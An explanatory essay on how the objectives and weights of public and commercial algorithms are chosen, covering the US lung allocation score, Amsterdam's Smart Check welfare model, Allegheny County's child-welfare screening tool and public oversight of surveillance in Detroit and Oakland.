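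Luo and colleagues describe the result as a better match between users and content. That is true if watching more means liking the feed more, the assumption the campaign set out to question. The ranking formula had no term for sleep, so the system treated a video urging people to go to bed like any other and learned from how much people watched it. A limit on hours, such as the one the New Mexico judge ordered for teenagers, does not depend on what the recommender learns from viewing.

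### What platforms have adopted

Platforms have adopted surveys most readily. Besides Kuaishou's two systems, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram have described using predicted survey answers in their rankings. At the workshop, several platforms said that at least one of their survey predictions was correlated with people returning to the service over the long term, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

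A ranking change can look good or bad for business depending on when the company measures its effects. Facebook once removed some of the ranking terms that penalise clickbait and other low-quality posts for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and risen within three months. A company relying on a one-week test like Kuaishou's could therefore reject a ranking that would have served both its users and itself, or approve one that users will tire of.

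The rankings that reduced polarisation remain experiments. Outside researchers imposed them through browser extensions, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge has not announced that Facebook, Reddit or X will use any of them. Some of its members are instead building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender for Bluesky and other apps that share its technical standard. It will let people choose such feeds. People who pick a feed designed to reduce hostility may already be less hostile than most, so researchers may learn little from them about how the same ranking would affect everyone else.

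## Turning stakeholders' judgements into weights

A platform that adds survey answers to its ranking formula still has to decide how much weight to give them, and so far the company or its researchers have decided. Some institutions have asked patients, doctors, volunteers or donors to help set the weights. Few people can say offhand that urgency deserves 27% of a score, so the usual method is to ask them to compare two things at a time and calculate the weights from their answers.

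### From comparisons to weights

In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), people compare criteria. Imagine that Ana, a nurse, is helping to decide who should get a donated organ. She thinks urgency is twice as important as survival after the transplant and four times as important as a short journey for the organ. She also thinks survival is three times as important as a short journey. These answers don't quite fit together, since two times three is six, not four. A standard calculation finds a compromise by multiplying the ratios in each row, taking the cube root, and scaling the results to add up to 100%:

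| | Against urgency | Against survival | Against short journey | Cube root of product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 56% |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 32% |
| Short journey | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 12% |

Ben, who arranges transport for organs, thinks survival is twice as important as either of the others, which gives weights of 25%, 50% and 25%. Averaging his weights with Ana's gives 40%, 41% and 19%, which neither of them would have chosen. Here is how two patients, rated from 0 to 100 on each criterion, would score:

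| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 90 | 30 |
| Survival | 40 | 80 |
| Short journey | 50 | 90 |
| Score with Ana's weights | 69.1 | 53.3 |
| Score with Ben's weights | 55.0 | 70.0 |
| Score with average weights | 62.1 | 61.7 |

Patient A gets the organ by a margin of less than half a point. If one more person with Ben's views had taken part, patient B would have received it, with 64.4 points to patient A's 59.7. An organisation that runs such an exercise therefore influences the result by choosing whom to invite.

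People can also compare whole cases, such as two patients, and leave a model to work out which criteria drove their choices. A common model is

$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i w_i (a_i - b_i)}}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two patients' ratings on criterion $i$. Suppose people choose the more urgent of two otherwise identical patients 73% of the time when their urgency differs by ten points. That implies a weight of about 0.1 per point. If they choose the patient with the shorter journey only 62% of the time for the same difference, its weight is about 0.05, so urgency counts twice as much.

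### Who weighted the American lung score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for allocating donated organs in the United States. Until March 2023 it sorted lung patients into groups by distance, blood type and age, then ranked them by a medical score within each group. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), a briefing paper for OPTN's board, points out that a very sick patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could not rank above a healthier one at 249. When analysts translated the old rules for adult donors' lungs into points, something OPTN had not done before, distance accounted for 81% of the total.

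The replacement is a composite allocation score. Each patient gets a rating from 0 to 100 on each criterion, and the score is the weighted sum of the ratings. The formula is fixed rather than learned, but two of its inputs, expected survival with and without a transplant, come from statistical models of past patients.

To help choose the weights, OPTN ran a public AHP exercise in the summer of 2020, which 196 people completed. According to OPTN (2020), 44% of them worked in transplant hospitals and 9% for the organisations that recover organs from donors. Most of the 57 people in the patient group had already received a transplant or were related to someone who had. Only 17%, about ten people, were waiting for an organ or related to someone who was. Many of the patients lived near Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part. OPTN's staff argued that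 informed participation mattered more than a very large sample. That is reasonable for identifying the trade-offs, but the answers of 196 volunteers can't show how the American public would settle them.

The groups disagreed in ways that reflected their work. Staff of the organ-recovery organisations gave more weight to efficient placement than others did. They ranked previous living donors highest, perhaps because kidney allocation rules already favour them. Most other groups put children and survival after transplant near the top.

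| Criterion | Implied by the old rules | Public exercise | Score in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 10% (with survival) | about 25% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | included above | about 25% | 25% |
| Biology that makes matching hard | 5% (blood type only) | unclear | 15% |
| Being under 18 | 4% | 22% | 20% |
| Having donated an organ | none | about 12% | 5% |
| Efficient placement, mainly distance | 81% | 10% | 10% |

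The public's weight for biology is unclear. Miller and Alcorn put it at about 40% in one place, but the other weights they report add up to more than 90%.

The final score's weights for distance and children were close to those from the exercise. The score also gave urgency and survival equal weight. The public had treated them as about equal, but the committee of specialists who wrote the policy had given urgency three times the weight of survival in its own AHP exercise. In later simulations, equal weights gave the best combined survival before and after transplant among the options the committee tested. The committee overruled the public on people who had donated an organ, because very few of them ever need a lung and extra points for them would have to come from another criterion.

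Participants' comments also changed what one criterion measured. The old medical score counted only the first year after a transplant, which some people objected was too short. The new one counts five years. Britain's liver score uses the same period, and its critics consider that too short.

### What a weight of 25% means in practice

The weight is only the maximum that a criterion can contribute. The urgency scale is steeply curved, so a patient who is unlikely to survive a day can get all 25 points, while one who should live for most of a year gets a fraction of a point. In monitoring data, half of the people who received lungs between late September 2023 and early March 2024 had 0.71 urgency points or fewer. For a typical recipient, a few points for height or distance could outweigh urgency, even though urgency has five times the weight of height. Participants in the 2020 exercise compared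 criteria, but the choice of scale affected who would come first as much as the weights did.

The first version of the score went wrong partly for this reason. Patients with blood type O can accept lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type. Within each distance zone, the old rules had offered lungs to patients with the donor's own blood type before those with a compatible one. The new score replaced that rule with up to five points for blood type. In simulations, a weight of about 5% had seemed best for equalising access, but after three months OPTN saw that type O patients were getting fewer transplants. On 27 September 2023 it changed the scale that converts blood types into points but left the weight at 5%.

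Weiss and Hawkins (2024), in *Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report*, compared three periods of about five and a half months. The rates are transplants per 100 patient-years, a measure that adds together all the time patients spent waiting:

| | Old rules | First version of the score | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant rate, type O | 256 | 218 | 263 |
| Transplant rate, type A | 324 | 470 | 437 |
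| Transplant rate, type B | 353 | 518 | 479 |
| Share of type O lungs that went to type O patients | 86% | 74% | 89% |
| Median wait, type O | 45 days | 55 days | 49 days |
| Median distance from donor to transplant hospital, all patients | 197 nautical miles | 369 | 424 |

The correction returned type O patients to roughly their old transplant rate, while patients with other blood types kept most of their gains. Type O patients still waited longest, and in October 2025 the lung committee was again discussing their access to transplants (OPTN, 2025).

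### Did the new weights save lives?

Over the first full year, the overall transplant rate rose by 16%, from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years. The rate at which patients died or became too sick for a transplant fell by 29%, from 24 to 17. OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* also reports that survival six months after a transplant did not change.

These are before-and-after comparisons with no control group, and the supply of lungs grew at the same time. According to Weiss and Hawkins, surgeons performed 3,047 lung transplants in the year after the change, up 11% from 2,741. The OPTN/SRTR annual report for 2024 also describes a large expansion in available donors. More lungs would have reduced deaths under the old rules too. A real benefit is plausible, because simulations that held the supply steady had predicted that these weights would cut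 waiting-list deaths by 40%. But the monitoring data can't show how much of the 29% came from the formula.

There is better evidence that the formula changed who received lungs. Type O patients' access fell when the score took effect and recovered when OPTN changed the scale. Lungs travelled roughly twice as far, as one would expect after the weight on distance fell from 81% to 10%. Children received the first offer for 11% of donors, up from 4%, but this added only four transplants because so few children need new lungs.

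The two new biological criteria were height and the share of donors whose organs a patient's antibodies would probably attack. Height was included because fewer donors' lungs fit short patients, and transplant rates rose for every height group except the tallest adults. Patients whose antibodies would probably attack organs from between 80% and 97% of donors had 140 transplants per 100 patient-years, compared with 371 for those with no such antibodies on record. There are no earlier figures for comparison, so the points may have helped, but access remained far from equal. The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* also finds persistent gaps for patients whose hospitals are cautious about accepting organs. These hospitals can turn down an offer even when points have moved the patient up the list.

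### How the board changed the weights

In October 2025 the federal agency that oversees OPTN reported that more lungs were being allocated out of list order, and said the rise correlated with the 2023 policy. The board asked the lung committee for a remedy, and on 20 November the board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight on efficient placement from 10% to 15% as an emergency measure, according to OPTN (2025). The other weights shrank in proportion. Urgency and survival each went from 25% to 23.6%, and being under 18 went from 20% to 18.9%. The change took effect in May 2026.

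An extra five points for being near the donor can decide who gets the lungs, because recipients' scores are close together. In the months after the blood type correction, the middle half of recipients had scores between 28.6 and 33.3, not counting their points for blood type.

*Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026), a campaign page by the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, says that the lung committee voted unanimously against changing the weights. According to the board's summary, the committee was unanimously uncomfortable with a change because out-of-order allocation was already falling, but it then voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, for a weight of 15% if the board insisted on acting. Both accounts could be true. The committee's hurried modelling linked weights above 15% to more deaths on the waiting list.

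OPTN had spent more than two years consulting on the original weights, but it invited public comment on the new ones only after adopting them. Several comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* object to this order as much as to the weights. The amendment expires after 12 months unless the board makes it permanent. The board had a legitimate concern, because a carefully weighted list is of little use if organisations skip over patients on it, but it still replaced the public's 10% when it no longer agreed with it.

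Lungs were the first organ to move to this kind of score. OPTN ran similar public exercises for kidneys and the pancreas. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports the kidney exercise. Neither exercise had led to a new score by November 2025. At that point, work on the other organs was on hold, and the board was discussing what the lung changes would mean for restarting it.

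### A food charity and a kidney exchange

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers take surplus food from donors such as shops to organisations that serve people in need. Somebody has to choose the recipient of each donation. Staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in, for example, travel time, local poverty and how recently they had received food. The researchers fitted a separate model to each participant's answers, but participants could write their own scoring rules instead if they thought those represented them better.

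When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks the recipients, and the system combines the rankings using the Borda count, a voting rule that gives more points for higher places. The choice of voting rule can change the result. Suppose three models rank a food pantry first, a shelter second and a school third, and two models rank the shelter first, the school second and the pantry last. With two points for first place, one for second and none for third, the shelter wins with seven points to the pantry's six, although most of the models put the pantry first.

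Lee and colleagues tested the system on past donations. It gave need more weight than the staff's actual choices had, sending more food to poorer areas and areas with worse access to food without making trips noticeably longer. Taking part also made people more aware of how the algorithm worked and exposed inconsistencies in the charity's decisions. But the results come from a simulation with a prototype, so they don't show that anyone received food they would otherwise have missed.

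*Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021) identifies a weakness in this kind of voting, using the example of a project it doesn't name. A participant trained a model that would keep voting on their behalf indefinitely, even if their preferences changed. A volunteer who gave little weight to travel time might give it more after petrol prices rise. An organisation could have each model expire after a year and then ask the participant to compare cases again.

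Many designers of allocation systems don't discuss such choices. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 75 papers and found that only about a third considered ethical issues when choosing what to optimise. It mentions a study of kidney exchange by Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) that did ask the public. In a kidney exchange, patients whose relatives are willing but incompatible donors swap donors with other patients in the same position. Survey respondents compared pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking habits and other health problems, and the researchers calculated priorities from the answers.

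The algorithm used those priorities only to choose between sets of swaps that produced the same number of transplants, so favouring one patient never reduced the total. In simulations, ranking types of patient changed who got a kidney, but the exact weights hardly mattered beyond the order they gave. This helps if ordinary people can't give precise numbers. It also means that a widely shared prejudice, for example against heavy drinkers, could prevent some patients from getting a transplant.

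### When people dislike all the options

San Francisco's public schools used an algorithm to assign places based on parents' rankings of schools and a set of priorities, including one for children from neighbourhoods with low test scores. Its designers wanted it to be transparent and fair. The school district later voted to replace it because families found it frustrating and it wasn't making education more equal. Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) concluded in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* that the system relied on assumptions about families that were often false, for instance that parents have the time and information to research many schools.

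Even a sincere ranking can fail to show what a family wants. A mother without a car might prefer a school across the city but rank the weak one nearby first because no bus would get her daughter to the other. The algorithm then assigns her daughter to the nearby school, and the district counts the family among those who got their first choice. Better buses or a better local school would help her, but she can't ask for either on a form that lists only schools.

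Robertson and Salehi (2020) argue in *What If I Don't Like Any of the Choices?* that when good places are scarce, satisfying individual preferences as far as possible can get in the way of justice, because it leaves the scarcity alone and treats choices made under constraint as what people want. They regard preferences as a useful signal, but want people to have fuller ways to take part in decisions. However, fuller participation, such as a series of public meetings, takes time that a mother with two jobs is unlikely to have. A short questionnaire may reach her when a meeting would not.

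The lung exercise had a similar gap, since quality of life was not among the six criteria participants could weigh. When OPTN discussed the results in 2020, government staff said there was a lot of interest in measuring it, and another attendee replied that it would be hard to predict from the data OPTN collects. A patient who cared most about climbing the stairs again could say so in a comment, but could not add it to the score through their answers.

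The organisation in charge usually sets these limits. Delgado and colleagues analysed 56 publications on participatory AI and interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects. The project's owners often decided who counted as a stakeholder and what role each would play. Sometimes they used stand-ins, as when an educational project asked teachers to imagine they were children. Several public-sector interviewees described laws that already required a risk-assessment tool, so the people affected could discuss only how officials would use it, not whether they should.

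## When affected people object to the objective itself

Organisations that consult people about an AI system rarely let them question what it is for. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) examined 80 published projects that described themselves as participatory. All 80 asked people about the user interface, for example how the software should explain its outputs. Only eight let them help shape the system's purpose, and only eight asked for their views on the model, the objective or the decision threshold. Most of the projects that used interviews, surveys or role-play to learn people's preferences did so only once.

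None of the 80 projects let participants rule out AI. This is partly due to the sample, because a project that participants had stopped would probably never have become a paper about designing AI. Researchers also told Delgado and colleagues that deadlines, funders and managers had forced them to scale back participation. One admitted that "participatory" could mean two hours of someone's time, and argued that this was better than nothing.

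Welfare recipients in Amsterdam and families in Pittsburgh questioned the purpose anyway.

### A fraud check designed to be fair

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, software that would pick which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers read every application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted to use the software instead so that it would investigate fewer people and more of the investigations would be justified. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

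This was a better objective than counting recovered money, because it also gave weight to the harm of needless investigations.

The model used 15 features, including a person's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, but left out sex, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model that lets staff trace a score back to individual features, trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, and set it to flag any application that scored above 0.56. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes as a weakness that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label was partly a matter of opinion.

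### Four measures of fairness

The city tested whether the first version of the model treated groups equally. The answer depends on the measure:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
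| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model is harder on non-Dutch applicants according to the first three rows, but harder on Dutch applicants according to the last, because a flag against a Dutch person was more likely to be a mistake.

The measures disagree because the two groups started from different rates. The table implies that investigators considered about 60% of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating, and 47% of the Dutch ones. Call this rate $b$. Let $F$ be the chance that the model flags someone with nothing to investigate, $D$ the share of flags that are wrong, and $T$ the share of problem applications that the model catches. These quantities are tied together:

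$$F = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{D}{1-D} \times T$$

The first fraction is 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.89 for Dutch ones. So if $D$ and $T$ were the same for both groups, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still be 1.67 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent Dutch one. No adjustment can equalise all three quantities while the rates differ, unless the model makes no wrong flags or catches nobody. The rates themselves are also doubtful, because if past caseworkers judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly than others, some of the 60% reflects their judgement rather than the applications.

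Amsterdam chose to equalise the second row, the share of each group that is wrongly flagged. It reasoned that a needless investigation does harm, and that each group should bear the same burden of it. It rejected the last row because it saw it as a measure of efficiency. The choice is defensible, but it protects groups better than it protects individuals. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, it would flag about 35% of innocent non-Dutch applicants and 26% of innocent Dutch ones, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch group was innocent.

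### The reweighted model and the pilot

The first version failed the city's chosen test. It wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. Human caseworkers were biased too, but they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The data team responded by reweighting the training data. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western ones. Among applications with nothing to investigate, it did the opposite. This weakened any link the model had learned between non-Western nationality and suspicion, and the gap almost vanished. The city didn't try to correct any other bias, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had widened.

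In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Investigations mostly went up, although the goal was to reduce them, and they were hardly more likely to find a problem. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low for ordinary applicants, among whom problems are much rarer than in the training data. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but the reversed bias was harder to explain.

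Some of that reversal could have been chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged one applicant in ten (both invented figures), a 22% gap would mean that it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men, a difference that chance could easily produce. On its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the city describes the bias analysis as inconclusive. It also says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and raised fewer false alarms, which contradicts the journalists. The disagreement is hard to settle from the pilot because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left nothing to compare it with.

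In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped Smart Check because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city had spent roughly €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's public entry on Smart Check, now lists the system as out of use but still includes more equal treatment among its advantages.

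### What the Participation Council asked for

Long before the pilot, the city had consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. Officials presented the plan in late 2021 and held two more meetings. In March 2022 the Council told the city to stop. It gave three reasons:

- Treating characteristics such as age as signs of risk was discriminatory.
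- Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic control.

In response to the first reason, the city cut the number of variables and removed age. In response to the second, it took extra care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, but it kept using the data. It did little about the third. City councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, and Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked. For 20 months, the city did not meet the main request, which was to stop.

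The 3% figure is weaker than it looks because Smart Check screened applications for serious errors as well as fraud, and an honest error can leave someone with a debt. But an agency can prevent errors without treating anyone as a suspect, which is the aim of France's pre-filled income forms.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Council would ever have approved it. He thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a member who has campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, confirmed that everyone had been against it. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, constant demands for documents, and officials' distrust of claimants, which it could not have done by choosing different features for the model.

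Cancelling the project also had a downside, because applications went back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, described the cancellation as "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet replied that recipients had always said the existing process was discriminatory. As of mid-2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on its caseworkers' biases.

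### Predicting removal in place of maltreatment

When someone reports possible child neglect in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, a call screener helps decide whether the county should investigate. State law requires reports of abuse or severe neglect to go straight to an investigator. Since August 2016, the screener has also seen a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The score is based on the estimated chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years.

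Allegheny County wants to know about maltreatment, but much of it never comes to light, so the county's tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the county needed an outcome that was common enough to predict and reasonably independent of its own staff. Removals offer that independence because a judge orders them, and the parents, the child and the county all have lawyers. The first version of the tool also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but the county dropped that target because a second report can have many causes besides serious abuse.

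*The Devil is in the Details*, an audit involving the American Civil Liberties Union, objects that removing a child is still the agency's own action. The score affects which families the county investigates, and a family that nobody investigates is unlikely to lose a child, so the tool helps produce the outcomes later used to judge its accuracy. The county limits this feedback loop by hiding the score from investigators.

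Some evidence suggests that the score tracks real danger. Among children with a score of 20, 0.65% had hospital treatment for a self-inflicted injury or suicide attempt, compared with 0.03% of those with a score of 1. This supports the proxy, but the proxy is still not the same thing as maltreatment. Yet the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years".

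How the score is displayed also matters. Screeners see one result for the whole household, based on its highest-scoring child. The ACLU audit gives the hypothetical example of a report about a five-year-old with a score of 5, whose 15-year-old sibling has a score of 18. The county would treat the household as high-risk and investigate unless a supervisor intervened. In the audit's data, this policy put 33% of Black households and 20% of other households in the high-risk group.

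### Who the county consulted, and what they said

In 2014 the county asked for proposals to build predictive tools. It then held six meetings about the project. Three early meetings were for funders and "key external stakeholders". The other three were open, and the county invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the ACLU, to discuss the work so far, the results and the timetable for introducing the tool. The county says their feedback influenced the tool throughout, but its answer on community involvement gives no example.

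Outside researchers later recorded affected people's fullest objections. In 2022 Stapleton and colleagues published discussions with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and charity managers. Participants said that predictive tools widened surveillance, repeated existing racism and made the agency more punitive than supportive. They thought the money would do more good if it went to families, and they wanted families to have more say. In a 2024 review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services listed these objections and concluded that they "did not appear justified".

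Evidence can settle some of these objections. The review cites an estimate that the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates, for the highest-risk reports, fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points after the tool was introduced. Critics cite a study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that following the algorithm alone would have produced a racial gap of 20%, and that the screeners' judgement cut it to 9%. Both findings can be true, since the tool may have led to a smaller gap than the old decisions did, and the screeners may have reduced it further by using their own judgement.

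A rough calculation can also test the objection about money. Developing and evaluating the tool cost about $1.19 million, and in 2017 the county received 11,751 reports of the kind the tool scores. Dividing the money among those reports would have provided a one-time payment of about $100 per report. That wouldn't change many families' lives, although the calculation leaves out the tool's running costs and the far larger cost of investigations and foster care.

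Showing that a tool is accurate doesn't address the complaint that the agency should support families instead of policing them. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) made the same criticism of the objective in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, after spending eight months in another American child-welfare agency. They recommended outcomes that build on a family's strengths, because tools that only minimise risk don't aim to improve children's lives.

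Allegheny County also uses a similar prediction for a different purpose. Its Hello Baby programme estimates the chance that a newborn will be in foster care by age three, and uses the result to offer support before anyone has made an allegation. *AI Mismatches* (2025), which compares the two systems, describes Hello Baby's design as better aligned with its goals. A wrong prediction in Hello Baby leads to an unnecessary offer of help rather than an unnecessary investigation. Some parents would presumably still object to the county scoring their baby.

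### Whether the tool made children safer

The county has commissioned more evaluation than most agencies. The first study, published in 2019, found that the tool had helped the county find more children who needed help without increasing the overall rate of investigations, and that racial gaps in opening cases had narrowed. It also found that the tool had not made individual screeners detectably more consistent or reduced repeat reports about the children whom screeners chose not to investigate.

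*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) studied a later version of the tool. The rate of removal from home within 180 days of an investigated neglect report fell by 2.7 percentage points compared with the years before the tool. The rate also fell by 1.5 points after the more serious reports that the tool doesn't score, so other changes probably explain part of the drop. The researchers warn that they could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of new county policies, or work out what would have happened without COVID-19.

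A fall in removals is also ambiguous, since it could mean that children were safer or that the county left more of them in danger. In its 2024 review, nearly eight years after the launch, the county still listed the tool's effect on child safety among the things it planned to evaluate. The think tank FREOPP reports that the tool's introduction was associated with 23% fewer child deaths and near-deaths. Those are the right outcomes to count, but here too, other changes over the same period could explain the fall. The nearest thing to direct evidence is a randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, where a similar tool narrowed the gap between Black and white children's hospitalisations for injury by 56%.

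### Detroit and Oakland

Objectors in Amsterdam and Pittsburgh had no power to stop what they objected to. Two American cities have given the public a more formal role in decisions about police surveillance.

Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval, and connected the software to a network of video cameras. Opponents organised against it for years. At a council vote in September 2020, the activist Tawana Petty said that Detroit was using racially biased technology on Black residents while predominantly white cities were banning it, but the council extended the contract. In 2021 it passed an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city adopts new surveillance technology. The ordinance has an exception for "exigent circumstances", and the police decide what those are.

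Oakland acted earlier, setting up a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016 after residents fought a surveillance centre at the port. The police now need the city council's approval for new surveillance technology, and the council must first consider the commission's recommendation and find that the benefits outweigh the costs. The police must also report every year on how they use the technology. But the commission has nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to give it documents it had requested.

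### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, use Allegheny, Detroit and Oakland to explain why agencies keep consulting people and then go ahead with their plans largely unchanged. They call the explanation the legibility trap, after political scientist James Scott's account of how states simplify what they govern. The trap has three conditions: an agency can account only for what it has recorded, it fixes the categories for recording participation before anyone speaks, and the input that would constrain it most, such as "don't build this", fits none of those categories. If all three hold, better workshops won't help.

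The paper analyzes 22 documents, eight about Allegheny and seven about each of the two cities. It examines who speaks in each document, what words describe the public's contribution, how officials justify decisions, where in the text the public appears, and what is missing.

Some of the best evidence for people who object to the objective comes from Allegheny County's ethics review. The county Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019) singles out as most important the reviewers' view that not using the most accurate measure would raise "significant ethical issues." If accuracy is the test, nobody has to ask whether a family's poverty should count as a sign of danger.

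The researchers' stronger claim is that demands not to deploy a system are "systematically absent from every official record". Allegheny's 2024 review, which is in their collection, partly contradicts this. It lists complaints about surveillance and punishment, and the view that the money should have gone to families, which comes close to a demand to scrap the tool. The researchers also quote the county's statement about its six meetings but end the quotation before it mentions the three open ones. That makes the consultation look narrower than it was, although inviting the ACLU is not the same as inviting parents under investigation. For the Detroit council vote, they rely on a radio station's report, which can't show what the council's minutes left out.

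Amsterdam, which they did not study, is a harder test. The city plainly reports on its research site that the Participation Council wanted Smart Check stopped, and explains why, so an institution can record a refusal.

A weaker version of the argument, that officials act on the objections that fit their categories, is still plausible. Amsterdam had a procedure for removing a discriminatory variable and used it, but had none for deciding that the whole project was disproportionate. Even the cancellation fits, since the city attributed it to a failed bias test, not to the Council's request. A simpler explanation, though, is that officials understood the request, disagreed with it, and had the power to carry on. Adding the question "Should this go ahead?" to the forms ought to stop more projects if the forms are the problem, but if power is the problem, it will only produce better records of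 the objections that officials override. A study could test the two explanations by comparing agencies that have similar powers but different forms. The three cases can't do this because they were chosen to illustrate different sides of the theory.

The coding also makes the theory hard to refute, because it counts missing community input as evidence for the trap, and input in an appendix as a sign that the agency considers it peripheral. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Introducing the Allegheny County Street Stabilization Team* (2026), a report on a newer programme that uses a predictive model for referrals, summarises its stakeholder meetings in an appendix, so the coding would give the county little credit for recording them.

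Pandey and Saxena say they would be wrong if good co-design alone, without outside legal authority, had ever given a community real control over a public AI system. They found no such case in the literature they reviewed. Amsterdam doesn't qualify, because elected politicians made the decision.

### Who should be able to say no

Perhaps elected politicians should decide. Nobody in Amsterdam voted for the Participation Council, and its members spoke for the people the city checks, not for taxpayers. The problem is worse in child welfare, where parents can attend a workshop and object to investigations, but a neglected four-year-old can't attend and ask for one. A researcher who had worked on such systems told Delgado and colleagues that children are stakeholders too, but "they don't have any agency".

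But this defence works only if elected bodies get to decide, and in these cases they often became involved late. Amsterdam's councillors heard about Smart Check after years of work on it, and Detroit's council had no say in the original contract. The ACLU audit argues that the developers of Allegheny County's tool made choices that amounted to policy without meaningful democratic oversight. One was a cut-off for selecting variables that the developers themselves called "rather arbitrary".

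Elections also give little protection to small groups. Amsterdam has about 35,000 welfare recipients among more than 900,000 residents, and a fraud check may be popular with everyone who will never face one. Oakland's arrangement partly addresses this. Pandey and Saxena describe its ordinance as containing a binding "no", but the elected council holds that power. The commission has the right to be heard first, and the police have to make the case for the technology. Such a commission would be harder to ignore if it had paid staff and a right to documents that it could enforce quickly.

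If Amsterdam had held such a vote in 2019, before it had spent anything on Smart Check, councillors could have weighed the project against other uses of the money. IJmker later suggested hiring more people to talk to residents in person. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city and opposed the project, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied.
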